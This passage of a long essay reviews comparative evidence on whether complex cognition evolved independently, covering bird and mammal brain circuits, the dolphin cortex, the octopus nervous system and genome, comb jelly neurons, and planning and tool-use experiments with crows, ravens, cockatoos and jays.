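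Their atlas made it possible to test Karten's proposal directly. If birds and mammals inherited the same circuit, the DVR neurons that receive sensory signals should resemble those in layer 4 of the neocortex. But their closest match in the mouse was in the piriform cortex. This suggests that birds' main visual circuit evolved from cells that once processed smell. It also fits Puelles's account, because the piriform cortex and the DVR share an embryonic origin.

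In birds, the hyperpallium and the nidopallium, which makes up most of the DVR, come from different parts of the embryo, and their cells remain mostly distinct until shortly before hatching. Yet in adult chickens, several cell types in the two regions are almost indistinguishable. Zaremba and colleagues compared which stretches of DNA were accessible in matching cells from the two regions and found no statistically significant differences. They also found no sign that cells had migrated between the regions.

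So two sets of cells with separate origins became alike within a single brain, perhaps because they do similar jobs. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins*, a 2013 review, had already suggested this explanation. Their convergence weakens arguments like Karten's, because adult cells can be similar without sharing an origin.

The atlas also contains evidence that birds and mammals inherited some types of neuron from a common ancestor. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neurons have clear counterparts in mice, and so do many neurons in its hippocampus, a region important for memory. Zaremba and colleagues think the receiving cells of the hyperpallium may share an origin with cells in layers 4 and 5 of the neocortex. The evidence that circuits evolved separately is therefore stronger for the DVR than for the hyperpallium.

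The first two papers are not fully independent, because they share a senior author, Fernando García-Moreno of the Achucarro Basque Center for Neuroscience.

### Comparing the DNA that controls genes

In the third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025), Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, a separate group in Leuven, studied enhancers, stretches of DNA that help determine which genes a cell switches on. Proteins attach to an enhancer at particular sites, and each type of cell relies on a characteristic combination of them. This combination can survive for hundreds of millions of years, even when the surrounding DNA has changed too much to recognize.

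The team trained separate deep-learning models on mouse, human and chicken cells to predict which type of cell uses a given piece of DNA. They then gave chicken DNA to the mouse and human models, which had not been trained on any. For cells other than neurons, the predictions matched almost one to one. Inhibitory neurons also use very similar combinations in birds and mammals, while excitatory neurons have diverged more. As a check, the team mutated one enhancer in mouse immune cells, and its activity fell when they changed the sites the models had marked as important.

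Hecker and colleagues did find one good match among excitatory neurons. Those in the mesopallium, another part of the bird DVR, most resemble neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex. The other two papers found much the same by different methods, so this similarity is probably real. An early draft of *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison* also matched the upper layers of the neocortex to the hyperpallium and nidopallium, which would have supported Karten's case, but the published abstract mentions only the deep layers.

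Even the agreed match does not fit Karten's hypothesis neatly. Many of the matched mammalian neurons send signals to the thalamus, whereas mesopallial neurons mostly connect to other parts of the forebrain. If both groups do descend from the same ancestral cells, their functions have diverged in the two lineages.

### What the common ancestor passed on

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Rueda-Alaña's co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Grillo's comparison can be extended to what the animals inherited. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, but from a forelimb both had inherited. Birds and mammals likewise inherited a pallium, with its inhibitory neurons, a hippocampus, some excitatory cell types and much of the DNA that controls them, but the arrangement of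 excitatory neurons into the main sensory circuits most probably evolved twice.

Suzuki and Hirata (2014), in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, proposed that the common ancestor of mammals and birds already had the types of neuron now found in separate layers of the neocortex, and that the two groups only arranged them differently. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that chick cells use individual genes typical of those neurons, but no group of cells used the full combination that defines a type of neocortical neuron.

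He, Streelman and Qiu (2026), in *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, extended the comparison to other vertebrates by combining data on about 300,000 forebrain cells from eleven species, ranging from lampreys to humans. Cells of the same type in different species generally resembled each other more than cells of different types did. This is only weak evidence for Karten's view, because the types are mostly broad ones, such as excitatory neurons or immune cells, and two animals can share all of these types but connect the cells differently. On the disputed regions, He and colleagues agree with Zaremba and colleagues that the bird nidopallium and hyperpallium group together, close to the reptile DVR.

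The DVR may be very old. Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, found that it is organized similarly in turtles and geckos, and argue that the common ancestor of all amniotes had one. But their comparison reaches back only to the common ancestor of reptiles and birds. Suzuki and Hirata place the origin of the elaborate DVR in that ancestor, after the split from mammals.

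It is also unclear whether birds and mammals inherited a way of making many neurons. In mammals, stem cells often produce intermediate progenitors, cells that divide again before becoming neurons and so increase the final number. If both lineages inherited this mechanism, it would be a good candidate for an unlikely innovation that later helped them both. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear equivalent in early chick embryos. Zaremba and colleagues also sampled later stages and found equivalent cells, though these seem to divide less than in mammals. They conclude that the common ancestor had such cells. Jiménez and colleagues could not detect the usual kind in turtles, so either turtles lost them or birds and mammals acquired them separately.

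Experts still disagree about whether the results favor Puelles or Karten. Quanta Magazine reports that Maria Tosches of Columbia University thinks Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün of Ruhr University Bochum, once a postdoctoral researcher under Karten, thinks the results fit Karten's view better. García-Moreno said that "both of them were right; none of them was wrong".

The disagreement matters less for Hard Intelligence than it might seem, because even if birds and mammals inherited a lot from their common ancestor, that ancestor had a small brain and no known complex cognition. Crows and apes descend from it through two lineages, and most of the evidence suggests that their main circuits evolved separately. But if the pallium or its cell types took great luck to evolve, both lineages would have benefited from that luck.

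### From chickens to crows and parrots

The studies of chickens, mice and geckos examined sensory circuits, and none of these animals is known for complex cognition. Planning and decision-making in birds depend heavily on the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region at the back of the nidopallium. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, describe it as the functional counterpart of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. In crows trained to report whether they had seen a faint stimulus, the activity of neurons in this region matched the bird's report, whether or not the stimulus had appeared.

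The part of a crow's brain that functions most like our prefrontal cortex is among the least like it in structure. It lacks the layered, cortex-like pattern of fibers found in birds' sensory areas, and it grows from a different part of the embryo than our prefrontal cortex does. This is good evidence that a crow's higher cognition did not come from an ancestral prefrontal cortex.

It is much weaker evidence that crows and parrots evolved intelligence independently of each other. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe a map of connections in the pigeon forebrain in which the same region is one of a few central hubs. Pigeons split from the ancestors of crows and parrots before those two lineages separated, so crows and parrots probably inherited the hub. They also inherited the DVR and the hyperpallium, which chickens have too. If the basic design of the bird forebrain arose by luck, crows and parrots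 both inherited the result of a single lucky event.

They enlarged it separately, by the different routes that Ksepka and colleagues traced. Their wiring also differs. Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie (2018), in *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, found that a nucleus linking the pallium to the cerebellum is much larger in parrots than in other birds, including crows.

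Crows and parrots therefore provide two tests of how easily an ordinary bird brain can evolve into a very capable one, but only one test of how easily the bird brain itself can evolve. Chickens and pigeons inherited the same brain design without becoming as capable, so the design alone was not enough.

### How whales rebuilt an inherited cortex

Unlike birds, dolphins inherited a neocortex, and the embryonic machinery for building one, from their last common ancestor with primates. That ancestor may also have passed on an easy way to enlarge it. Finlay and Darlington (1995), in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, found that brain regions in mammals grow in a predictable relation to one another. The neocortex forms late, so when a species makes neurons for longer, its neocortex grows more than the rest of the brain. Primates and dolphins could both have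 evolved large brains largely by extending the period in which neurons are made.

A dolphin's cortex still looks unlike a primate's. It is thin, but so heavily folded that its total surface is larger than a human's. Layer 1, the outermost, is unusually thick, and layer 2 is densely packed with cells. Layer 4 is absent or reduced to a trace. This is a major change because in most mammals layer 4 is where signals from the thalamus mainly arrive, and in primates it is well developed even in much of the prefrontal cortex. Anatomists suspect that these signals enter a dolphin's cortex through the upper layers instead, but confirming this would require invasive experiments that nobody is likely to do.

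The large-scale layout differs too. Recordings from living dolphins, mostly by Soviet researchers in the 1970s, placed the main areas for vision and hearing side by side near the top of the brain. In primates, these areas are separated by wide stretches of cortex that combine information from several senses.

At least one of these peculiarities is probably too old to be part of how dolphins became intelligent. Butti and colleagues (2014), in *The cerebral cortex of the pygmy hippopotamus*, found that pygmy hippos also lack layer 4. Unless hippos lost the layer separately, it disappeared before whales and hippos split, when their ancestors still had small brains. The whale cortex would then have changed structure millions of years before it grew larger.

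The same study weakens a popular argument that von Economo neurons are a shared basis for advanced social intelligence in great apes and whales. Researchers once thought only humans and other great apes had these large, spindle-shaped cells, but *Structure of the cerebral cortex of the humpback whale* (Hof and Van der Gucht, 2007) reported them in humpback whales. Pygmy hippos also have them and are mostly solitary, so the cells may have more to do with large brains, large bodies or ancestry than with intelligence.

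Dolphins show that complex cognition doesn't require a primate's arrangement of cortical layers and areas, although it is disputed whether their cortex has enough neurons to rival ours. Dolphins and primates both descend from a small mammal that already had a neocortex, so dolphins are evidence about a shorter stretch of the path to complex cognition than birds are. If the neocortex was a rare piece of luck, dolphins and primates both inherited the benefit, and only the birds show that a lineage could reach complex cognition without one.

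## Nervous systems and genomes: how independent octopus intelligence is

Birds and humans both inherited a vertebrate brain, but octopuses are much more distantly related to us, and biologists disagree about whether the small wormlike ancestor they share with humans had a brain at all. If it had only scattered nerve cells, the octopus lineage evolved almost all the steps from the first nervous systems to complex cognition separately from ours. If it had a simple brain, both lineages inherited it.

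### The octopus brain and arms

An octopus's brain forms a ring around its gullet. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* describes more than 30 lobes in three main parts. Two large optic lobes process signals from the eyes and store visual memories. The part below the gullet controls movement and the internal organs. The part above the gullet combines information from the senses and helps store long-term memories. This part includes the vertical lobe, which is central to learning.

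*The octopus genome and the evolution of cephalopod neural and morphological novelties* (Albertin, Simakov and colleagues, 2015) puts the octopus's whole nervous system at nearly half a billion neurons, more than six times as many as in a mouse's brain. The central part has only about 200 million cells. Most of the neurons are in the eight arms (Mental Floss, *First Entire Octopus Genome Sequenced*), and a nerve cord runs down each arm.

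Octopus nerve fibers also lack myelin, the fatty insulation that lets thin vertebrate fibers carry signals quickly. Without it, fast long-distance fibers have to be thick, so fewer fit. Albertin and colleagues suggest that this is why an octopus's most complex wiring is in local circuits.

Despite its size, the octopus brain has the same basic design as other mollusks' brains, with cell bodies in an outer layer and a tangle of fibers inside. Mollusks belong to Spiralia, a large group that also includes earthworms and many other worms. Brains in this group range from the very simple ones of microscopic rotifers to those of octopuses. Gąsiorowski, Børve and colleagues, in *Molecular and morphological analysis of the developing nemertean brain indicates convergent evolution*, argue that complex brains evolved more than once within Spiralia alone. Together with the simple ring-shaped brain of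 *Nautilus*, this makes it very unlikely that octopuses and humans inherited a complex brain from their common ancestor, though researchers still dispute whether they inherited a simple one.

### Whether the common ancestor had a brain

Some animals, including many jellyfish, have a nerve net, a mesh of neurons spread through the body. In a central nervous system, neurons cluster into a brain, nerve cords or smaller clumps called ganglia. Vertebrates, insects and earthworms have central nervous systems. But acorn worms, which are more closely related to us than octopuses are, have mostly a nerve net. Either their ancestors lost a central nervous system, or our lineage gained one after the octopus lineage split from it.

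The best-known argument for inheritance comes from a marine worm, *Platynereis*. Denes, Jékely and colleagues (2007), in *Molecular architecture of annelid nerve cord supports common origin of nervous system*, studied the embryonic tissue that becomes its nerve cord. Each lengthwise stripe of this tissue has its own combination of active genes and produces particular kinds of neuron. Neurons that use serotonin form nearest the midline, for example, with motor neurons farther out. Vertebrate embryos have matching stripes that produce matching neurons. The team concluded that the common ancestor of the worm and vertebrates had the same arrangement, and therefore a central nervous system. In a later review, *Evolution of bilaterian central nervous systems*, Holland, Carvalho and colleagues (2013) also found considerable evidence for a single origin.

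Andreas Hejnol and Mark Martindale argued in 2008 for a much simpler first bilaterian, resembling the small marine worms called acoels. If acoels and their relatives branched off before all other bilaterians, their simplicity might be inherited from that ancestor, but their position on the tree is still disputed. *Genomics Sheds New Light on the Ancestral Bilaterian Opsin Repertoire*, from 2025, supports the early split by counting how often animals must have lost genes for light-sensitive proteins. An early split requires four losses, whereas placing the acoel group beside starfish and acorn worms requires eleven. But *Marine flatworms as windows into the evolution of bilaterian neuropeptide signalling*, published in September 2026, still treats both positions as open.

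Even if acoels split off early, they would be evidence about the first bilaterian, but the ancestor that octopuses share with humans lived somewhat later. A brain could have evolved in between. Some acoels may also have become simpler over time, so a diffuse nervous system today isn't necessarily ancient.

Martín-Durán, Pang and colleagues (2018), in *Convergent evolution of bilaterian nerve cords*, tested the argument from stripes by looking for the same gene patterns in a wider range of animals. They found none in rotifers. In the larvae of brachiopods, which are clam-like shelled animals, most of the stripes appeared in the skin but did not line up with the nervous system. A ribbon worm came closer to the pattern, with three of the genes active in or near its two nerve cords. The hardest case to explain by inheritance was *Owenia*, which belongs to the same phylum as *Platynereis* and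 has the same kind of nerve cord but lacks most of the pattern. The team prefers the explanation that the genes originally marked out regions of the body surface, and that vertebrates, insects and some worms separately came to use them to arrange nerve cords.

*Owenia* also complicates the argument that nerve cords evolved separately, because it and *Platynereis* inherited their cord from a common ancestor but now build it with different gene patterns. An inherited cord can evidently persist after the genes that pattern it change, and an inherited brain circuit might likewise persist after changes in how embryos build it. The missing stripes therefore weaken the case for an inherited cord but don't show that cords evolved separately. The study also concerned cords in the trunk, and the ancestor could have had a cluster of neurons in its head without any cord.

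Two papers from 2026 lean towards early centralization. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, argue that nerve nets in different animals have little in common except being spread out, whereas many central nervous systems share detailed similarities, as one would expect if centralized systems were inherited and nets evolved repeatedly. They revive a 19th-century proposal by the embryologist Francis Balfour, in which a ring of nerves around the mouth, like those in some jellyfish relatives today, stretched into a pair of nerve cords. Jékely also co-wrote the *Platynereis* study. Alon and Chipman (2026), in *Nervous system centralization as the evolutionary scaffold for body segmentation*, find that several genes that divide the bodies of worms, insects and vertebrates into segments seem to have had older roles in building nervous systems. They infer that centralization came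 before segmentation, but describe the debate about its origin as ongoing.

If the common ancestor had no central nervous system, octopuses are evidence about almost all of the evolution between the first nervous systems and complex cognition, where Shulman and Bostrom thought convergence counted against extreme difficulty. If it had one, octopuses can't show whether centralizing neurons took unusual luck. Other animals suggest that centralizing a nervous system is not especially hard, although some of them may have elaborated on clusters they inherited. Box jellyfish have four sensory centers, each with two lensed eyes and its own cluster of nerve tissue, and Jokura and Jékely think that bundles of nerve fibers formed several times within the acoel group.

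In either case, most of the evolution of complex cognition was still to come. Limpets and earthworms descend from the same ancestor as octopuses, but their cognition is far simpler.

### What changed in the octopus genome

Early vertebrates duplicated their whole genome more than once, and some biologists think the spare genes made complex bodies and brains possible. Several researchers had suspected that octopuses' genomes were duplicated too, because octopuses have so many chromosomes. When Albertin and colleagues sequenced the genome of the California two-spot octopus, they found no sign of whole-genome duplication. Most of its genes resembled those of limpets and marine worms, but a few gene families had expanded enormously.

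Protocadherins are proteins on the surface of cells that stick to matching proteins on other cells. In mammals, they help developing neurons survive and connect to the right partners. The octopus has 168 protocadherin genes, while humans have 58 and a limpet, an oyster and a marine worm have 17 to 25 each. The octopus genes are most active in nervous tissue, which suggests that they do a similar job there, although most evidence about what protocadherins do comes from mammals.

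Octopuses and vertebrates evolved their large sets of protocadherins separately and by different means. Vertebrates get much of their variety by joining different opening segments to a shared ending when their cells read a cluster of genes. Octopuses and squids gained theirs through the duplication of entire genes. Albertin, Medina-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Genome and transcriptome mechanisms driving cephalopod evolution*, counted 288 protocadherin genes in the longfin squid and 220 in a bobtail squid.

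Some of the growth seems to have happened separately even in squids and octopuses, whose lineages split about 275 million years ago. *The gold-ringed octopus (Amphioctopus fangsiao) genome and cerebral single-nucleus transcriptomes* dates one burst of gene copying in octopuses to about 65 million years ago and another, in some species, to between 14 and 8 million years ago. Dates this recent would fit Mussini's view that the common ancestor of coleoids was much less intelligent than a modern octopus. The copying could have happened earlier, though, because neighboring copies of a gene sometimes overwrite one another, which makes old duplicates look new.

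The octopus also has nearly 1,800 genes for C2H2 zinc finger proteins, many of which switch other genes on or off. Its relatives have 200 to 400, and placental mammals have 500 to 700. But Albertin and colleagues also found an enlarged set in amphioxus, a small fishlike animal with a very simple brain, so having many of these genes is clearly not enough for intelligence.

MicroRNAs provide a closer parallel with vertebrates. These short molecules attach to the RNA copies of genes and usually reduce how much protein a cell makes from them. *MicroRNAs are deeply linked to the emergence of the complex octopus brain* (Zolotarov, Fromm and colleagues, 2022) reports 138 microRNA families in octopuses, compared with 107 in chickens and 100 in zebrafish. Ninety of the octopus families arose after the octopus and oyster lineages split, while oysters gained only five in the same time.

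Of the 90 families, 12 are shared with *Nautilus*, 43 arose in the ancestors of all coleoids, and 35 are known only from octopuses. Thirty-four of the 43 are most active in nervous tissue. The places where the new microRNAs attach have also changed less between two octopus species than comparable stretches of RNA, which suggests that they do something useful.

Zolotarov and colleagues know of no comparable growth in the number of microRNAs outside the vertebrates, and suggest that microRNAs may even be necessary for complex brains. Two cases are too few to establish that, and the team did not test it by removing microRNAs from octopuses. If they are right, octopuses become more important as evidence, because coleoids expanded their set of microRNAs independently. Birds and mammals both inherited an enlarged set from early vertebrates, so crows, dolphins and humans could all owe their intelligence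 partly to one lucky expansion.

Coleoid cephalopods edit their RNA on a scale unmatched in vertebrates. Cells normally copy a gene into RNA and build a protein from the copy. An editing enzyme can change single letters in the copy, so that the protein no longer matches the DNA. Liscovitch-Brauer, Alon and colleagues (2017), in *Trade-off between Transcriptome Plasticity and Genome Evolution in Cephalopods*, found tens of thousands of editing sites shared among coleoid species, with editing concentrated in the nervous system. *Unraveling ADAR-Mediated Protein Recoding*, a 2025 review, reports 54,287 to 86,230 protein-changing sites across four species. By contrast, *Genomic and Transcriptomic Analyses of Bioluminescence Genes in the Enope Squid* cites a finding that mammals share editing locations in only 25 genes. *Nautilus* does not edit heavily either, according to *The Current State of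 Cephalopod Science*, a 2018 review, so heavy editing probably began in coleoids after their lineage split from that of *Nautilus*.

The benefits of RNA editing are disputed, so it may not explain coleoid intelligence. Under one hypothesis, editing mostly repairs the effects of harmful mutations, so an animal would do just as well with the correct letter in its DNA. Shoshan, Liscovitch-Brauer and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Proteome Diversification by Nonsynonymous A-to-I RNA Editing in Coleoid Cephalopods*, found that this hypothesis does not explain how the editing sites evolved, and argue that many are useful because they let an animal make more than one version of a protein. Zolotarov and colleagues still consider the main function of editing unknown. Editing also limits how freely genes can evolve, because the enzyme needs particular sequences around each site to be preserved.

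Coleoid genomes were also rearranged. Albertin, Medina-Ruiz and colleagues infer that an ancestral set of 21 or 22 chromosomes broke up and mixed into at least 32 groups of genes before octopuses and squids separated. *Nautilus* mostly kept the old arrangement. *Emergence of novel cephalopod gene regulation and expression through large-scale genome reorganization* identifies hundreds of new gene clusters that resulted, including a set especially active in the nervous system. Early jawed vertebrates also went through a period of rearrangement, but it followed genome duplication.

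Complex cognition therefore requires neither genome duplication, which did not occur in octopuses, nor mass editing of proteins, which does not occur in crows or apes.

### Eyes, synapses and other shared parts

The eye is a useful comparison because biologists know more about which of its parts octopuses and humans inherited from their common ancestor. Both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina. The human retina grows out of the embryonic brain, and its nerve fibers run across the front, leaving a blind spot where they exit. The octopus retina forms from the skin, and its fibers leave from the back, so it has no blind spot. The two lineages evidently evolved their camera eyes separately.

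Yet both eyes detect light with opsins, a family of proteins that their common ancestor already had, though the two lineages use different branches of the family in their main light-detecting cells. They also share PAX6, a gene that helps start eye development in many animals. In the 1990s, Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel found that the mouse version of the gene could make extra eyes grow on a fruit fly's legs and wings. The extra eyes were fly eyes, because PAX6 starts the process and the fly's other genes determine what kind of eye grows.

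An inherited PAX6 gene therefore doesn't imply an inherited camera eye. PAX6 also has other functions, and is one of the genes expressed in the nerve-cord stripes. The common ancestor could have used it in a patch of light-sensitive cells or a simple nervous system.

Octopus and human brains also share many of their parts. One example is the DLG family of proteins, which help hold together the receiving side of a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Mammals have four DLG genes and fruit flies have one, a difference that had contributed to the idea that vertebrate synapses are uniquely complex. Albertin and colleagues found three in the octopus, but also three in the limpet. More generally, the gene families involved in signaling between neurons were about as large in octopuses as in related invertebrates, and not systematically smaller than in vertebrates.

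The limpet comparison shows that these parts alone do not make an animal intelligent, and the octopus's large brain must depend heavily on how its lineage multiplied and arranged them. The comparison does not show that the parts were easy to evolve. Octopuses and humans inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so if the origin of neurons took luck, both lineages benefited from it.

### Whether neurons evolved twice

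Comb jellies might provide a separate test of whether neurons evolved more than once. These transparent marine predators look like jellyfish but swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. They have neurons, whereas sponges and placozoans (very small, flat animals that creep over surfaces) have none. Genetic studies in the 2010s suggested that comb jellies branched off before all other living animals, including sponges. If so, either the ancestor of all animals had neurons and sponges and placozoans later lost them, or neurons evolved once in comb jellies and again in the ancestors of jellyfish, octopuses and humans.

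The neurobiologist Leonid Moroz favors two origins for nervous systems. His team's evidence, described in the Nautilus magazine article *Evolution May Be Drunk, But It’s Serious About Making Brains* (2014), is that comb jellies seem to lack serotonin and dopamine, two of the chemicals that other animals' neurons use to signal. The gene *elav*, which is active in the nervous systems of other animals, is also active only outside the nervous system in comb jellies. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* adds that comb jellies have distinctive synapses and signaling molecules.

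Comb jellies also have unusual wiring. Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution*, found that neurons in the net under a young comb jelly's skin are fused into a continuous network. In the 19th century, Camillo Golgi thought all nervous systems were like this, but Santiago Ramón y Cajal's view that neurons are separate cells prevailed. The fused net is weaker evidence of a second origin than it first appears. According to *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, some other animals also have fused neurons, and the comb jelly's net is more likely to be a later specialization.

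The missing chemicals also don't settle whether neurons evolved more than once, because the common ancestor could have had simple neurons before either lineage developed its present chemistry. Biologists still disagree about whether comb jellies or sponges branched off first, and a single origin is easier to explain if sponges did. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, from December 2025, concludes that jellyfish neurons and ours almost certainly share an origin but leaves open whether comb jelly neurons do too.

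If comb jellies evolved neurons independently, observer selection would not explain it, because comb jellies are not our ancestors. This second origin would therefore be evidence that an animal without neurons can acquire them fairly easily, which octopuses provide no evidence about. It would not show that animals themselves evolve easily, and both comb jellies and our own ancestors would still have inherited cells that could release and detect chemical signals.

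Combining comb jellies with octopuses would have the same weakness as Armstrong's chain from octopus to dolphin. Comb jellies never developed complex cognition, and intelligence might have been much harder to evolve from a nervous system built on their neurons than from the kind octopuses inherited.

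## Experiments with crows, ravens and parrots

Researchers can use brains and genomes to work out how separately two lineages evolved, but they can only tell how clever the animals became from their behavior. The argument from convergence requires crows and parrots to do roughly what apes do, using more than the simple learning abilities that birds and mammals inherited from their small-brained common ancestor. Researchers have plenty of evidence that these birds succeed at difficult tasks, and argue mostly about how the birds do it.

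### Making and combining tools

New Caledonian crows make tools from twigs and leaves to pull insects out of wood. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik of Oxford University gave two captive crows a hooked wire, a straight wire and a small bucket of food at the bottom of an upright tube. After the male took the hook away, the female, Betty, bent the straight wire into a hook and lifted out the bucket. The researchers then provided only straight wire, and Betty made a working hook in nine out of ten trials. Nobody had trained her to do this, so she seemed to have pictured the tool she needed before making it.

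Christian Rutz and colleagues at the University of St Andrews found a simpler explanation in 2016, when they gave natural plant material to 18 wild-caught crows. Ten of the birds bent their twigs while making tools, using much the same movements as Betty. The species apparently bends twigs anyway, so Betty may have applied an old habit to a new material. That explanation works less well for rooks, which are not known to use tools in the wild. In a 2009 study of only four captive rooks, Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery reported that the birds also bent straight wire into hooks to lift a bucket, though they had already used ready-made hooks.

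Goffin's cockatoos, small Indonesian parrots, can use two different tools for one job. In 2023 Antonio Osuna-Mascaró, Alice Auersperg and colleagues in Vienna put a cashew in a box behind a paper membrane. A bird needed a short pointed stick to pierce the paper and a longer flexible strip to fish out the nut. Seven of ten birds worked this out, two of them within 35 seconds of their first attempt. The birds might have solved two problems in turn, picking up each tool only when they got stuck. To test this, the team placed the box where birds had to climb or fly to it, and sometimes left out the membrane. Some birds carried both tools in one trip, and did so more often when the box required both. Tool use seems to be rare among wild Goffin's cockatoos, so an inherited habit is a less plausible explanation for their tool use than for Betty's.

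### Saving a tool for later

Animals need more foresight when they have to pick up a tool long before they can use it. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised adult ravens, four in each version of the task. Critics had dismissed earlier evidence of planning in the crow family as a specialized instinct for storing food. Kabadayi and Osvath avoided this objection by testing tool use and bartering, because ravens do not habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter in the wild.

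In the tool version, each raven learned that a particular stone opened a box containing food, and that other objects did not. The next day it saw the baited box but had no stone. An hour later, in another place, an experimenter offered it a tray with the stone and three useless objects. The box was brought back 15 minutes after the raven chose. On average the ravens chose the stone and later used it in 11 out of 14 trials. One female invented a way to open the box without the stone, so the researchers dropped her from the later tool tests. In the bartering version, the ravens had learned to trade a token for food with a particular person. They picked the token 143 times out of 144 and later traded about 78% of the tokens they had picked.

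Even when the wait was 17 hours, the ravens chose and used the right object about nine times out of ten. Kabadayi and Osvath also added a small treat to the tray, so a bird had to give up food now to get better food later. The ravens always took the treat when the tray held no tool or token, but passed it up about 73% of the time when it held one. They passed it up every time when they could use the object almost at once, which Kabadayi and Osvath take as evidence that the birds were considering how long they would have to wait for the reward and did not just like the object.

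The first trials matter because the ravens could not yet have learned from the results of their choices. The raven picked the useful object in all eight first trials (four birds in each version). Random choice among four objects would achieve that about once in 65,000 attempts. But the ravens had learned before these trials which object led to food, so the result rules out guessing but doesn't show that they were thinking about the future.

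### What learned associations can explain

The most general objection to experiments like this one is that animals may succeed through associative learning, in which they gradually learn that certain objects and actions tend to lead to rewards. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this objection by simulating the raven experiment and an earlier one with bonobos and orangutans.

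In Lind's model, an object that regularly comes before something valuable becomes valuable itself. After each experience, the learned value of an object changes by

0.2 × (value of what came next − current value of the object).

The better food has a fixed value of 6 and the small treat a value of 2. Suppose the person who trades tokens for food starts with a value of zero. That value rises to 1.2 after one trade, 2.16 after two, and nearly 6 after many. The token comes before the person in each trade, so its value also rises, with a slight lag. By the end of the ravens' 35 training trades, the token is worth almost 6. A simulated raven therefore prefers the token to the treat without anticipating what will happen in 15 minutes.

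The simulated animals chose the right objects well above chance and did better when the delay was short. The simulated ravens also did better than the simulated apes, as the real ones had. Lind attributes this difference to training, since the ravens had more practice and had also learned that the other objects were useless. However, the real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ravens did. When Lind removed the rule that lets objects acquire value, the model failed completely. Some researchers reject associative explanations after ruling out only simple models that lack this rule.

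A simulation shows only that an explanation could work. According to Kabadayi and Osvath, monkeys fail such tasks, although they too learn by association. But Lind could reply that success depends on how much training the animals get and how readily they explore. A better experiment would stop rewarding correct choices during the test, so the animals could not keep learning from them.

In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) doubt that better experiments will settle such disputes. Researchers usually define cognition as the use of internal representations, which stand in for things the animal cannot currently perceive, but they do not agree on what behavior would prove that an animal has one. A result can fit both the idea that a crow represents its future needs and other explanations. Barton and Barrett cite tool choice by New Caledonian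 crows as a case still in dispute. They also ask why crows are called "feathered apes" when nobody calls apes wingless crows, and they think that researchers look for human abilities in other animals and then call whatever they find convergence.

Lind notes that most vertebrates and invertebrates are capable of the two basic kinds of associative learning, so the common ancestor of birds and mammals probably was too. If the ravens needed only associative learning, their success would be poor evidence that planning evolved twice. However, associative learning may be powerful. Lind points out that artificial systems using similar principles have beaten the best humans at chess and Go. Ravens and apes may have started with the same inherited kind of learning and separately evolved the memory, attention and curiosity to do much more with it. That would still be convergence, but only in the improvements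 to the basic mechanism.

### Jays that store food

Food-storing experiments may not provide the independent evidence of planning that they once seemed to. In a 2007 study by Raby and colleagues, California scrub-jays spent alternate mornings in two rooms, one with breakfast and one without. When the experimenters let them store food one evening, the jays put more in the room where they had gone hungry. This was their first chance to store food there, so they could not have learned to do this from earlier results. But jays may tend to spread each kind of food evenly, which would also lead them to put food where they had found none, without planning for breakfast.

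Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, designed an experiment in which a jay that planned ahead would make the opposite choice from one that spread its food evenly. Nine Eurasian jays visited one of three rooms each day for nine days. The room changed on a three-day cycle, and the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. If a jay found peanuts on its first and third visits to a room and macadamias on its second, spreading food evenly would mean storing macadamias, the scarcer food there. Planning would mean storing peanuts, because a jay that had followed both cycles would expect macadamias on the next visit. The jays did neither and distributed food about equally among the rooms. Eight of them did so again in a version that compared food with no food.

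This study used a different species and a harder problem than the scrub-jay study, so it was not a direct replication. A jay might plan for a reliably empty room but fail to track two overlapping cycles. Each bird also had only one test per experiment. The result weakens the evidence for planning in jays but does not show that they cannot plan.

Another set of findings about jays has held up less well. Earlier studies suggested that jays protect their stores by taking account of what a watching jay can see and which food it wants. Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches*, tested for both effects in five experiments, some of which repeated earlier work. They gave the storing jay one tray that the onlooker could see and another behind an opaque screen. Hiding the food should have mattered more when the onlooker had not already eaten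 its fill of it. But in that condition the median jay put only 17% of its items in the hidden tray, compared with 50% when the onlooker was full. This difference was the opposite of the one predicted, and it was not statistically significant. The team included Nicola Clayton, who had co-written some of the original studies, so hostility to the idea is an unlikely explanation for the result. An accompanying commentary, *The elusive perspective of a food thief* (Zeiträg and Jacobs, 2021), describes the jays as failing to consider other jays' viewpoints and desires, which is a slightly stronger claim than a test of seven birds can support.

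### Numbers, sequences, shapes and probabilities

Several experiments test whether birds can learn abstract rules and apply them to new cases. Andreas Nieder's laboratory in Tübingen has run many of them with carrion crows. In 2022 Diana Liao and colleagues there trained two crows to peck brackets on a touchscreen in a nested order, such as { ( ) }. Placing one structure inside another of the same type is a form of recursion, which some linguists consider central to human language. When the crows saw new combinations of brackets, they produced nested orders about 40% of the time, roughly as often as young children did on a similar task and more often than monkeys without extra training.

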